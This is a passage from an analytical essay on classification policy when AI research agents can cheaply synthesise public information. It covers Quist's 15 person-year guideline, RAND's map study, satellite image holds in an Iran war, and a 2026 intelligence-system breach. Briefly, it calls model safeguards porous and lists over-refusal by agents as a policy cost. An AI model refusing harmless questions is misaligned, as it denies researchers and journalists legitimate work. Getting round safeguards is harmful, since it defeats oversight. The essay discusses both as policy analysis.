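These examples concern research and engineering, and the argument is weaker for compilations of public facts. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist rejected a rule that would classify any compilation that took substantial effort to produce. He thought effort should count only when the work required scientific expertise, and compared this to copyright law, where most federal appeals courts did not protect a compiler's labour by itself. Under his approach, a clerk's table of public records would stay unclassified even if it had taken years to type. An agent's report is only partly clerical work, and his objection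 applies only to that part.

### The 15 person-year guideline

Quist knew of only one official attempt to specify how much effort a discovery must require to justify secrecy. It appeared in the rules for the Smyth report, the official history of the atomic bomb project. One rule allowed the report to include information that 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover within a year in "a well-equipped college lab".

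Quist derived from this a general guideline that classifying scientific information was not worthwhile if an adversary could obtain it with less than 15 person-years of work. He considered the figure still appropriate more than 45 years later.

The original rule was narrower. To appear in the report, information also had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. Quist says that competent scientists also had to know it already or be able to deduce it, but an "or" in the rules he quotes suggests that this was an alternative rather than a requirement. The report left out the construction of the bomb.

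The guideline also assumes that the scientific principles are known and the remaining work is fairly routine, such as measuring how readily an element absorbs neutrons. The original rule had a time limit, so a discovery that would take one person 15 years would not have met it.

Effort is not one of the executive order's conditions for classification, so the guideline is only an aid to judgement. Officials have also kept information secret when producing it took far less effort than the guideline's limit. Livermore's physicists designed their bomb in about three person-years, a fifth of that limit, but almost every detail became Secret Restricted Data. Officials may protect even what a small team can discover if disclosing it could do enough harm.

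### A 15-year task in three weeks

Suppose an agent can do in three weeks what would take people 15 person-years, and the task consists entirely of reading, calculating and comparing documents. If an agent's week counts the same as a person's, the agent is 15 ÷ (3/52) = 260 times faster. Publishing the result would save an adversary with a similar agent only three weeks of work, so the result would no longer qualify for secrecy under the guideline.

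Many scientific secrets also require experiments, which an agent with only documents and a computer cannot perform. If a project takes *E* person-years and a share *s* of that is desk work, the effort with an agent is

*E*′ = *sE*/260 + (1 − *s*)*E*

| Effort without an agent | Share that is desk work | Effort with an agent | Below 15 person-years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 person-years | 100% | 0.06 | Yes |
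| 60 person-years | 80% | 12.2 | Yes |
| 60 person-years | 50% | 30.1 | No |
| 300 person-years | 90% | 31.0 | No |

The last project is nine-tenths desk work but stays well above the limit, because its experiments alone take 30 person-years.

The need to check answers can also keep a result above the limit. Suppose the agent produces 100 candidate answers in its three weeks, only one of which is correct, and testing each takes half a person-year. An adversary who tests them in random order will need about 50 tests on average, or 25 person-years. A government document that identifies the correct answer would save that work. Officials therefore have a good reason to keep their own confirmed version secret, even if a private agent's unconfirmed report would save its readers very little work.

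If officials still want to prevent an adversary from reaching the conclusion, they have to consider its sources. The benefit of withholding a source is the extra effort an adversary needs without it. Withholding a measurement adds 20 person-years of work if the only way to replace it is by experiments that take that long, but withholding a paper achieves almost nothing if a second public paper implies the same measurement. Easier synthesis therefore strengthens the case for protecting a few sources that are hard to replace, but not for protecting every page an agent might read.

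An agency could look for those sources by running its own agent many times and removing a different source each time. This would miss cases where two papers contain the same measurement, because when one was removed, the agent would still succeed by using the other. Testing every pair would take far more runs, since 3,000 sources form about 4.5 million pairs. The agency would also have to keep its findings secret, for the same reason the Energy Department cut the bibliography from the Livermore reports.

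### RAND's review of federal maps

The best-documented study of whether it helps to withhold public data predates AI agents. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies removed maps and other geographic data from their websites. Two federal mapping agencies then asked RAND, a research organisation, how useful such data would be to an attacker.

In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) analysed what attackers would need to know, then checked whether public sources contained it. They searched more than 5,000 federal websites from 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, and examined the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. They also looked for similar information in more than 300 non-federal sources.

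In RAND's study of public federal geospatial datasets, fewer than 6% of the datasets, at most 37, seemed potentially useful to an attacker. Less than 1% were both useful and hard to replace. The study's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), gives the number as four, all of which agencies had already withdrawn. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

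Public maps could help someone choose a target, but planning an attack required details such as current security practices. Baker and colleagues thought attackers were more likely to get these details by visiting the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew that type of facility.

The study supports the view that withdrawing a map does little when other copies exist. But it was an expert assessment and did not test whether withdrawing data had ever prevented an attack. Its published counts also cover individual datasets rather than combinations. The 629 datasets form 197,506 pairs, and an agent could search these for revealing combinations much faster than a research team could in 2004. The agent could also read the textbooks and trade journals, though it could not visit the site.

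RAND proposed that officials ask whether information would be useful to an attacker, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether the security benefit of withholding it exceeds the harm to everyone else. Withholding can harm fishing crews, who need accurate charts, and emergency services, which need current maps. Agents make it easier to investigate whether information is available elsewhere, because an official can ask one to find a substitute.

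### Satellite images in the Iran war

A more recent case involved AI, though mainly to recognise objects in images. FlightGlobal reported that in February 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision located and tracked two American aircraft carriers on their way to the Middle East. On 4 April the American satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. According to Shakil (2026), the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this. The Wire (2026) reported that Planet applied the restriction retroactively from 9 March.

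Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) relays an ABC News report of an American defence intelligence assessment. The assessment, which came from one side in the war, concluded that Iranian forces were using MizarVision's images and that automatic labelling let them identify bases and equipment in minutes instead of hours.

The 15 person-year guideline is a poor test for information that quickly goes out of date. A few hours of labelling is a trivial effort by that guideline, but saving those hours could matter a great deal in a war. A ship travelling at 40 kilometres per hour is at most 20 kilometres from where a satellite photographed it half an hour ago, but after two weeks it could be more than 13,000 kilometres away.

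Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did. His point is strongest for ships and vehicles. A two-week-old image of a building is still useful, although an adversary may have older images of it. Lair guessed that the government's real motive was embarrassment over what such images had revealed about the war.

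It is unclear whether the restriction protected anyone, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of Iranian targeting before and after it. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* points out that the American government cannot control Chinese companies that sell image analysis by subscription. The government was able to sanction MizarVision, but the company posted the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement.

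The harm to journalists is clearer. According to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026), news organisations had few other widely available tools for verifying strikes and assessing damage in places reporters could not easily reach.

### Four policies and their costs

Governments could respond to cheap synthesis in at least four ways. Quist describes the drawbacks of secrecy for science, and news organisations have reported the loss of satellite images. Most of the other drawbacks in this table are inferences.

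| Policy | Cost to science | Cost to journalism | Cost to arms-control research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold more source material | Fewer people can check results or build on them | Reporters lose evidence | Outside experts depend more on government claims |
| Restrict agents' answers | Agents refuse some harmless questions in fields such as reactor physics | Agents refuse some questions about military events | Agents refuse many ordinary questions, because these resemble dangerous ones |
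| Limit access to the most capable agents | Foreign and independent scientists fall behind | Freelancers and small outlets may not get access | Critics of a government may need its approval |
| Control materials and equipment | Laboratories face more paperwork and delays | Very little | Very little |

Withholding source material works best when one government controls every good source and has not yet published it. In the Iran case, competing satellite companies made such control unlikely. A short delay burdens outsiders much less than permanent secrecy and may provide most of the same protection for information about moving forces.

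A company can restrict answers more easily if it hosts its own model than if it has released the weights. Zhang and Henderson describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous". A determined adversary can switch to an open model, while an arms-control researcher who uses a commercial agent has to accept its refusals.

Limiting access would hinder adversaries, at least until comparable agents became available elsewhere. It could also exclude people whose work is valuable because they are independent. Howard Morland was a freelancer who refused a security clearance, so he would probably have failed a strict vetting process. Such limits can also be crude. The June 2026 order against Anthropic forced the company to shut off the two models for everyone.

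Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have agents that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments might focus more on "downstream interventions", but don't specify any. For nuclear weapons, the obvious candidates are controls on plutonium, enriched uranium and the equipment that produces them, because someone whose agent has perfected a design still needs the material to build it. John Aristotle Phillips wanted his term paper to show the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

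These controls are the best supported of the four for nuclear weapons, because they still work after a design is public. They do much less to protect a map of fibre-optic cables or a submarine's sailing date. A telephone company can lay a second cable and a navy can change the date, but both cost money, and the navy must first realise that somebody has worked the date out.

### The November 2026 breach

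Intelligence agencies also synthesize large amounts of public information, and a recent breach raises the question of how valuable that work is to someone who steals it. The New York Times reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) that hackers got into a system American agencies use for open-source intelligence, which is analysis of public and commercially available information. The breach affected the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

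Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, reported that the breach had exposed some unclassified information but no classified material, according to people familiar with it. It was unclear which information the hackers had compromised. The same people believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. Some early signs suggested that China might be responsible, but investigators did not know who had done it.

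The value of such a system to an attacker therefore has to be inferred. The news articles, satellite images and purchased data in it are worth roughly what it would cost to collect them again, and agents are lowering that cost. Finished analysis is worth more, because experienced analysts have already removed the mistakes and decided which sources to trust.

Records of what the analysts looked for could be even more useful to an adversary. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who said that searches and topics would give an adversary "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". An outside AI agent could read every public page the analysts had read and still not know which ones interested them. It is not known whether the hackers obtained any search records.

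The compilation rule would let officials classify a sufficiently revealing collection of searches. But Bernstein noted that these systems must stay connected to the public internet to work, which makes them hard to secure. An agency could keep the search records on a separate classified network, though its analysts would find it harder to return to earlier work.

Research agents make the problem worse because they can leave much fuller records than a person's search history. An agent may log why it ran each search, which sources it rejected and which questions it could not answer. Deleting the log would leave less for a hacker to steal, but would also remove the evidence a reviewer needs to check the agent's report.
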